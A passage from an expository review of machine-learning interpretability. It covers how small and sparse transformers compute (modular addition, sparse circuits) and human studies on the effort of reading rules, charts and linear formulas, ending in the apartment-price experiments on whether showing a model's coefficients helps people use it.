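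A bank can use a computer to do this search for applicants, but they may still want to check the result. If the bank tells an applicant that more savings would have got them the loan, they can put the new value into any type of model and look at the output. It is harder to check that no smaller change would have worked. A claim that three features guarantee the decision is easy to check for a linear model, by setting every other feature to the value that counts most against that decision and adding up the points. For a neural network, this check is coNP-complete, so the applicant may have to trust the bank if the network is large.

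## Small and sparse neural networks

Complexity proofs about neural networks in general do not settle whether people could understand a network with few parts or few connections between them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability investigate this by tracing a network's internal calculations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

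### Adding on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed the inner workings of a very small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It has one layer and only adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it also got nearly all the others right.

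Anyone who can subtract 113 can predict this network's outputs. But its weights, about 227,000 judging by the published dimensions, compute sines and cosines and contain nothing that looks like subtraction.

The method is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. The first step replaces each number with the cosine and sine of its angle:

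| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
| 3 | 90° | 0 | 1 |

The second step combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1 o'clock. Nothing had to subtract 12, because angles start again after a full circle. The last step scores every possible answer c:

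score = cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c

One o'clock scores 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 each score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. The answer is the hour with the highest score, which is one o'clock.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by running the calculation with five larger step sizes (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large) and adding the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

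To find this, Nanda and colleagues noticed that values throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a repeating pattern into waves, and found five important frequencies. Formulas with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while removing all the others made them slightly better. The researchers write that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", although the network had one layer and they knew the right answer to every sum.

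The network's outputs would not have revealed its method. It memorized the examples during roughly the first 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric procedure gradually took over, but the error on both the training sums and the unseen ones stayed flat.

### The same answers by other routes

Similar networks can learn a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many small transformers to add modulo 59 and compared those that reached perfect accuracy. Some used the procedure above, which the researchers call the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which works with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint lies at 15°, and doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock.

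The Pizza method cannot always distinguish different sums using a single circle. For example, 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock. The networks compensate by combining several circles with different step sizes. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for 33% of sums, while three circles together gave the right answer for 91%.

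Only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), their account of the Pizza also does not explain how one part of the network doubles the angle; they listed its outputs for all possible inputs to confirm that it does.

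In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really different algorithms. They argue that the networks all narrow down the answer by combining several rough clues. In the same way, someone could identify a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of computing the clues. Both descriptions can be right. The general description covers more networks, but only the detailed one explains why a Pizza network has trouble with opposite numbers.

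People also need the right mathematics to understand a network. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use nearly every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this impression to the choice of Fourier transform, which suited addition but not multiplication. When numbers are written as powers of the same base, multiplying them means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers analysed the same network in terms of these exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the network became readable.

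### Setting most connections to zero

Larger networks are harder to analyze because a single neuron often plays a part in many unrelated calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers to continue Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), each neuron in these models has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

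The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, a program searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when all other parts were fixed at their average values.

One task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two values at each point in the text. The first is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later layer uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where its sign determines the closing mark. When the researchers deleted only the circuits from the network, performance on the tasks collapsed.

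In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if it is a list inside a list. The circuit does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 words or symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 40 they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A programmer would probably guess that the model counts the open brackets. That explanation is easy to understand and works for short lists, but only someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted where it would fail.

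Circuits in a dense model were roughly 16 times larger than circuits with the same accuracy on the tasks in a sparse model that predicted code about equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size also made it worse at predicting code. The team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

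However, when the researchers added neurons but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, the model predicted code better and its circuits got smaller.

### Checking the circuits

A small circuit is useful only if it describes what the full model does. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with short English sentences and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. He then gave the search program a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model was unlikely to have learned such a rule. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

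Some nodes also had a different function once the program had removed the rest of the network. One node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. In a task with two names, many circuits failed almost completely when both people were the same sex, while the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori attributes these problems to the search for circuits rather than sparse training. He also switched off the unused parts completely instead of fixing them at their average values, and suspects that this made his circuits less faithful.

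*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) describes a related problem. Sheng and Fu trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. The two kinds of model seemed to share many components when a fixed rule broke ties between equally important ones, but far fewer when ties were broken at random. So a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour may not be the only one that does.

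In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. For example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule also worked reliably on new text.

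| Model | Non-zero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 15% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The two story models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity made weights about six times as likely to have a short description that held up, but roughly nine in ten of the weights left in the sparse model still had none. Some of them may have a meaning that the test missed, because the rules could refer only to nearby words. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does.

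A network can also be made sparse by limiting how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only 8 could be active at a time. A language model described what activated a neuron, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61% for those of a dense model that predicted text equally well, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons as the dense one, so judging by neuron count would have wrongly suggested that the dense model was easier to understand.

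### Simple behaviour and simple mechanisms

A network's behaviour can be cognitively simple while its mechanism is not. People can predict the addition network's answers almost perfectly with a rule they learned from reading clocks, but few would guess that it uses trigonometry. If understanding means prediction, as in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues, the network supports their view that a simple architecture is not necessary. But the support is weak, because most networks do things that nobody can state in one sentence, while the researchers who trained this network chose a task people already knew and trained it until it made almost no mistakes.

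Making a neural network small or sparse is not enough for people to understand its mechanism. Sparsity reduces the number of connections to examine, but it doesn't give each of them a meaning. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability, and that concepts in their more complex circuits are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

A defender of sparse models can reply that sparsity makes it feasible to work out what the parts of a circuit mean. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand. In a circuit with nine connections, a researcher can propose a meaning for each one and test it. The same work could take weeks or fail if the circuit had 16 times as many connections and its nodes each had several functions. The comparisons between sparse and dense models support this reply,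 because short descriptions worked more often for the sparse ones.

The evidence that people can understand these networks more easily is weaker. Language models wrote the descriptions of single weights and neurons, and the OpenAI team chose its three circuits because they looked simple. The team expects the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and suggests that people may need automated tools to understand them.

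## How much effort it takes to read weights, curves and rules

The number of connections in a circuit or nodes in a tree is only a guess at how much effort a reader will need. Other researchers have measured that effort more directly by giving people a model or an explanation, timing them, and checking what they can do with it.

### What aliens like to eat

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow readers down most. They used decision sets, which are if-then rules that people can read in any order. The rules were about imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding on a sunny day, might want either spices or vegetables with grains. A second version had the same logic but matched symptoms to drugs, so that mistakes would feel more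 serious.

Participants answered three kinds of question. They chose a food or drug that fitted the rules, checked whether a suggested one was right, or said whether the verdict would change if one fact about the alien were different.

Separate experiments tested three kinds of complexity. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each result (2 or 5). The second varied the number of new concepts in the rules (1, 3 or 5), each a combination of conditions, and whether a concept was named and defined separately or written out in full wherever it occurred. The third varied how many times the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from two to five.

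The researchers told people to put accuracy first and speed second, and analysed the times of correct answers only. On average, each change added or saved this many seconds:

| Change | Food rules | Drug rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each result | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out, not named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

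Readers took about 24 seconds longer with five new concepts than with one, but only 8 or 9 seconds longer with ten rules than with two. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two versions, and the effect of repetition in neither. Some programs that learn decision sets try to keep the rules from overlapping, which limits repetition. On this evidence, they would help readers more by limiting new concepts.

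None of the changes clearly affected accuracy, probably because people took more time instead of making more mistakes. The what-if questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, and people got more of them wrong.

In their longer report on the experiments, Lage and colleagues had predicted that named concepts would save time, because a reader could handle one term instead of several. Instead, the names slowed readers down, perhaps because the definitions made the rules harder to scan. Shapiro, by contrast, found that named parts made his chess trees readable, but his names meant something to chess players, whereas the participants in these experiments met each term for the first time and used it for a single question. Lage and colleagues suggest repeating the test with familiar concepts and with concepts that readers use more often.

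The times come from a selected group. The researchers recruited 900 online workers and excluded more than half, nearly all for failing the practice questions. The average person would presumably find the rules harder than the remaining workers did.

A single count of complexity may not suit every model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's performance to guide the choice among accurate models, and the best-fitting measure of simplicity seemed to vary with the dataset. Sabbatini (2026), in *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems*, proposes a measure that also varies with the reader. It counts the rules, the conditions in each and the alternatives joined by "or". It adds a penalty if the rules have a fixed order, because the third rule, for example, then applies only when the first two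 do not. Each reader has a tolerance for each source of difficulty. Sabbatini stresses that logically equivalent models can take different amounts of effort to read, as the courier's two formulas did.

### Counting the turns in a curve

Charts need a different measure of reading effort. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimated the effort of reading an additive model's curves by splitting each curve into sections wherever it changes direction, so a curve that falls and then rises has two sections. Earlier studies of graph reading had found that these reversals slow people down because they can no longer follow a single trend.

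To find out how much each element costs, the researchers asked 305 online workers to study and memorize sets of charts covering 4, 8 or 12 features. Some features had a curve, some a straight line in a chart of its own, and some a single bar showing the weight. The reading times fitted this formula:

log(reading time) = 0.039 × curve sections + 0.071 × straight-line charts + 0.048 × bars + terms for the reader

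The last part of the formula covers a constant, the reader's age and how well they remembered the charts. A curve had between three and four sections on average, so it added about 0.13, nearly as much as three bars. Replacing four bars with one informative curve can therefore reduce the load. The formula accounts for only about a third of the variation in reading times, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effort any one person will need.

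COGAM, the researchers' program, uses this measure to simplify additive models. It smooths some curves, turns others into bars and drops the least informative features. Different combinations of these changes produce models that vary in accuracy and cognitive load, and a designer can choose among them. On two of four datasets, some of these mixed models were about as accurate as the full additive model and no harder to read than a short linear one. On another, higher accuracy required more cognitive load.

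The researchers then tested three models of Boston house prices on nearly 400 people: a short linear model drawn as bars, a full additive model drawn as curves, and a mixed model. Participants studied the charts and redrew some of them from memory. Then, with the charts in view, they answered what-if questions, such as how much the price would change if one factor rose from one value to another.

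| | Linear | Mixed | Full additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to study the charts | shorter | shorter | longer |
| Memory of the charts | better | better | worse |
| Answers to what-if questions | worst | middle | best |

The linear model was quicker to read than the full additive model and easier to remember, but people used it least accurately. To answer a what-if question from a curve, they could subtract one height from another. With the linear model's bars, they had to multiply the weight by the size of the change, and some found negative weights confusing.

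The type of chart changed along with the type of model, so this result isn't clear evidence against linear models. If the researchers had drawn the linear effects as sloping lines, people might have answered as well as they did with curves. Self-reported mental effort did not differ between the groups, although reading times did. About four in five people who tried to join the study failed a test of basic chart reading, so many users might struggle with all three versions.

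### Arithmetic and shortcuts

People can also choose how much effort to put in. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained small neural networks to classify wines as high or low quality and mushrooms as edible or poisonous, using six features for each. They then explained each network post hoc by approximating it with a linear model and a decision tree. The explanation agreed with the network in 90% of the cases participants saw.

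The researchers first listened to 24 students think aloud and identified seven strategies. To predict the network's answer from weights, some students used approximate calculation, multiplying the most important values by their weights and roughly adding the results. Others used what the researchers call feature attribution. They remembered which way each feature pushes the answer and judged by eye whether its value was high or low. With a tree, students followed the branches.

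Students used the other four strategies to change the network's answer by altering one feature. Those with weights worked backwards, either by arithmetic or by intuition. Those with a tree moved a feature past one of its thresholds. Some repeated a change they had made in an earlier case, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer simulation of a reader. It also simulates forgetting, so a threshold or weight that the reader hasn't used recently is harder to recall. The simulated reader learns to prefer strategies with a high value of

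value = usefulness − γ × expected time

Usefulness is the probability that the strategy succeeds, and γ is how much each second of thinking lowers the strategy's value for this reader. Suppose that adding up weights takes 11 seconds and is right 75% of the time, while following a tree takes 9 seconds and is right 72% of the time. If γ is 0.02, the values are 0.53 for the weights and 0.54 for the tree, so the reader should follow the tree. If γ is 0.01, they are 0.64 and 0.63, so this more patient reader should add up the weights.

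The main study had 340 participants. Some saw weights, some saw rules, and some saw a mixture of both. Everyone had to answer some questions with the explanation on the screen and others from memory. These were the clearest differences between the formats:

| Task | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting wines from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Predicting mushrooms, explanation shown | 65.6% | 78.7% |
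| Changing the answer for wines | 43.6% | 26.8% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two rows. Weights suited the wine data, where features had more nearly linear effects, and rules suited the mushroom data. The decision tree for mushrooms was also slightly smaller, which may have helped.

Rules were harder to remember than weights. When people had to recall the tree instead of looking at it, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wines. People with weights did about as well from memory as with the explanation in front of them. To use a tree from memory, someone has to recall the first test, its threshold and which test comes next, and an error at any step can lead to the wrong branch. Someone using weights can manage by remembering the direction of a few effects, such as "more alcohol, better wine".

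The researchers also varied the size of the explanations, using trees two or three tests deep and linear models with three or six non-zero weights. Within this small range, size made no significant difference to accuracy, and the format and the data mattered more.

CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy closely for predictions (a correlation of 0.91 across the conditions) and less closely for changes (0.72). It also offers an explanation based on readers' strategies. On wines, where the numbers were awkward to add, simulated readers were right 73% of the time with feature attribution and 48% with approximate calculation. On mushrooms, calculation was more accurate, at 63% compared with 53%. When simulated readers had to change an answer using rules, they repeated an earlier change in about 43% of cases, which was quick but the least accurate strategy. The simulation inferred these choices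 of strategy from people's answers, so they are less certain than the accuracy figures.

Some readers give up on an explanation altogether. In *CoAX*, a companion study, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) listened to 20 students using charts that rated how important each feature was to a prediction. When the chart didn't show which answer each feature supported, some students looked for patterns in the ratings and ignored the features' values. Others got confused and went back to guessing from the values alone. When it did, all the students settled on adding up the bars. The second chart contained more information, but students could see more easily how to use it.

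### Dropping details or grouping them

A designer can shorten an explanation by leaving details out or merging them. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested the two methods separately in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, using invented rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. According to one rule, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it lives in water or in mud.

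If every flower in the set has spiky leaves, the spiky-leaves condition never affects the answer, so removal deletes it from the explanation. Clustering merges "water" and "mud" into one condition, "water or mud", because both lead to the same conclusion. Neither change affects how the rule classifies these flowers.

Just under 100 people took part. For each kind of plant, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new ones without explanations. One group got full explanations, one got clustering, one got removal and one got both clustering and removal. The two groups with clustering made fewer mistakes than the group with full explanations. Removal on its own had no clear effect on accuracy.

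The group with both changes answered faster than either the group with full explanations or the group with clustering alone. Its explanations differed from those of the second group only in leaving out irrelevant details, so Saribatur and colleagues attribute the reduced effort to removing them. They conclude that grouping details improves understanding and removing irrelevant ones reduces effort.

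The evidence for this neat division is weak. People were not significantly faster with removal alone than with full explanations, perhaps because the removal group had only 15 people. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). Still, clustering alone improved accuracy without a clear gain in speed, so measuring only effort would not have shown this benefit.

The explanations were no longer on the screen when people classified the new plants, so the times measure the effort of applying a rule, not of reading it. People who had never seen the irrelevant conditions may have had fewer things to check. The clusters also had no names of their own. Neither did the written-out concepts in the alien experiments, which readers handled faster than named ones.

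### Longer rules can be more convincing

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports five experiments in which online workers saw pairs of machine-made rules, typically a shorter and a longer one, and chose the more plausible. The workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas they weakly preferred longer ones.

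For example, a courier firm could explain late deliveries with the rule "if the round is long, it will be late", or with "if the round is long, has many stops and crosses the city centre, it will be late". The second rule gives more reasons, so it may sound more convincing even if the two are equally accurate. But it takes longer to check and covers fewer rounds. A rule is plausible if people would accept it, and they can accept a rule without being able to apply it.

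Longer explanations can also help people understand. Lage and colleagues cite a study in which Kulesza and colleagues varied how much an explanation told people about a recommendation system. People needed fairly complete explanations to form accurate mental models. A short explanation saves reading time, but readers have to guess what it leaves out.

In one small study, people also agreed more about which explanations were simple than about which made sense. *Simplicity is not as simple as you think* (Sinha, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations that highlight the words behind a program's judgement of a text's sentiment. Three people chose which explanation in each pair was simpler, meaning it highlighted fewer words, and which was easier to make sense of. The correlations between different people's choices were 0.84 to 0.92 for simplicity but only 0.23 to 0.32 for sense. The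 correlation between choosing an explanation as simpler and choosing it as more sensible was 0.27. Three people are too few to represent readers in general, but these results suggest that the number of highlighted words is a poor guide to what a reader will find clear.

### Correct explanations that many people could not use

Researchers who develop post-hoc explanations usually try to make them more correct, meaning closer to what the model does. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps people predict what the model will do. They generated curves and hid a peak or a dip in each among random wiggles of similar size. A simulated AI put curves with a peak in class A and curves with a dip in class B. Because the peak or dip was hard to find, a coloured band marked it.

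The band was fully correct for one group. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the band so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

| Correctness of the band | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
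| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The groups whose bands were 70% and 55% correct did clearly worse than the group whose bands were fully correct, and their performance was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, so even a small loss of correctness might reduce performance.

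Among people shown fully correct bands, some predicted the AI very well, while others did little better than chance. The AI's rule could be stated in one sentence, but the researchers did not tell participants what it was. The band showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that a peak meant one class and a dip meant the other.

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what pattern the AI had used. In the group with fully correct bands, 31 of 51 people named a wrong one, such as the curve's overall trend. Some people who named a wrong pattern had predicted the AI's answers accurately, so a prediction test alone would not have shown that they misunderstood it.

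## Apartment prices: when seeing the model did not help

In most of these experiments, people only had to work out a model's output. People who use a model at work must also decide whether to accept that output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a simple, visible formula helps with both. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. They publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so readers can tell the planned analyses from those added after the team saw the data.

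### One formula, shown or hidden

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York City's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four randomly assigned groups also had a model to help them. The model used either just the number of bathrooms and the floor area or all eight features, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

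The two-feature model was

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, this gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000. The eight-feature model gave $957,560. The researchers rounded every prediction to the nearest $100,000, so all four groups saw $1 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

To make the predictions match, the researchers gave the eight-feature model the same constant and the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area as the two-feature model, and fitted only the other six. They then chose ordinary apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed. Differences between the groups on these apartments therefore can't be due to one model being more accurate.

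The hidden model was the same linear formula, but for all participants knew, it could have been a deep neural network. The experiments therefore test what people gain from seeing a simple formula, and don't show what they would gain from replacing a neural network with one.

Participants practised on ten apartments. For each one, they saw the model's prediction, estimated the price themselves, and then learned the real price. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The first ten of these were ordinary, and the last two had odd layouts.

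### Predicting the model and following it

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The version published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Presentation | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between own estimate and the model's | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
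| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people guessed the model's output best when they could see the two-feature formula. Their average error was about a third lower than that of people who had the same model with its coefficients hidden. The error was still large, given that anyone who did the sum would have been within $50,000 of the rounded prediction. Some participants must have estimated roughly or skipped the calculation.

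The eight-feature model was linear and used familiar features, but people predicted its output no better when they could see all eight coefficients than when the coefficients were hidden. This supports the "not sufficient" half of the claim by Popowski and colleagues.

The second planned hypothesis was that people would follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. But their estimates differed from the two models' predictions by almost the same amount ($155,000 and $151,000, p = 0.5). Following either model would have made people more accurate. Judging by the published data, the models' rounded predictions for these ten apartments were off by about $165,000 on average, and every group's own estimates were off by more.

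In an unplanned analysis, people with the visible two-feature model rated their confidence in its predictions a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. They did not follow it more closely, and the difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

### One bedroom, three bathrooms

The two odd apartments exploited a flaw that anyone can find in the formula. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One of the apartments was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which squeezed one bedroom and three bathrooms into 726 square feet:

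350,000 × 3 + 1,000 × 726 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms nearly double the prediction. The eight-feature model's prediction also rounded to $1.5 million.

The researchers suspected that people who could see the formula would be better at catching such mistakes. But they registered only the hypothesis that the groups would differ, because someone who understands a model might also trust it more. For the three-bathroom apartment, the four groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who did not (p = 0.003).

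For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ in the planned comparison of how far people's estimates were from the model's. In an additional analysis, people who could see the model's coefficients were further from the real price than people who could not. People without any model came closest to the real price, although they had done worst on the ordinary apartments.

New York's high prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. This time they registered the prediction that visible coefficients would make people correct the model's mistakes less. The three-bathroom apartment again showed the effect (p < 0.001), but the evidence from the two-bathroom apartment was weaker (p = 0.069). People were again best at guessing the output of the visible two-feature model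 but did not follow it more closely.

The effect is small compared with the differences between individuals. By a calculation from the published tables, seeing the coefficients accounts for about 1% of the variation in how far people deviated from the model on the three-bathroom apartment in the first experiment, and about 3% in the second.

### Eight visible coefficients

After all four experiments, the researchers made an unplanned comparison, using the first two, between the visible eight-feature model and the other three presentations. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the largest errors in estimating real prices. The difference in price errors was trivial in practice, at no more than $16,000 on apartments that cost $1.2 million on average, but the difference in guessing the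 model's output was up to $129,000.

A reader has to do eight multiplications and add the results to calculate a prediction from this model. The coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative because that number overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that this may have looked like a mistake and led people to doubt the model.

The number of weights mattered less in the wine and mushroom study, but that study went only from three weights to six, while the apartment study went from two to eight. The apartment formula also involved much larger numbers.

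### Guessing before seeing the model

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a different measure of how much people follow a model, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard of any model. In a pilot study, the researchers had instead introduced the model at the first apartment. People who could see the two-feature formula began making first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they remembered the price per bathroom and per square foot and did the calculation themselves. This spoiled the measurement, but it suggests that people can learn a short formula by using it.

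In the planned comparison, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model (0.64) and the hidden eight-feature one (0.60). Telling people that the hidden model's predictions came from a "human expert" made no difference either.

This comparison leaves out half of the groups. The weight was 0.64 for both visible models, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for the hidden ones, and the published tables show a significant overall effect of visibility (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, people followed visible models slightly less on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016). The finding that people did not follow the simple, visible model more closely therefore holds for the planned comparison, but across all four groups, showing the coefficients had small effects that differed in direction between the experiments.

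On the odd apartments, people with visible coefficients were no longer worse at correcting the model (p = 0.85 for the one with three bathrooms). One of the two reasons the researchers proposed is information overload. The coefficients may draw attention away from the apartment itself, but people who have already priced an apartment have had to look at it.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they made their final estimates. Those who could see the two-feature formula had guessed accurately, so for the three-bathroom apartment they had a high number in front of them. Those who could not see the coefficients had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. If anchoring was at work, guessing the model's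 prediction accurately made people worse at correcting it.

### A warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step so that nobody could anchor on their own guess. Everyone had the two-feature model. Half of them saw a red message on the odd apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers reused the three-bathroom apartment and invented an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million. These were people's average estimates:

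| Apartment | Visible coefficients | Hidden coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people with visible coefficients again stayed closer to the model on both apartments (p < 0.001), so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000, and the researchers could not distinguish the remaining gap from zero. They had planned all of these tests.

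Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible formula distracted people and that the warning brought their attention back. The distraction they mean is visual overload, in which a crowded display hides what matters, not a full working memory.

The results fit this account but don't establish it. The visible version added only two coefficients and a constant to the screen, which is little information to cause overload. If the amount of information were the cause, eight coefficients should have hampered correction more than two, but in the earlier experiments the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on correction. The message also asked people to take the odd layout into account, so it may have worked partly as an instruction. The formula may also have persuaded people, since reading that each bathroom is worth $350,000 gives them a reason to accept a high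 price for a three-bathroom apartment. The researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking, so these explanations remain open.

### Looking for a flaw or pricing an apartment

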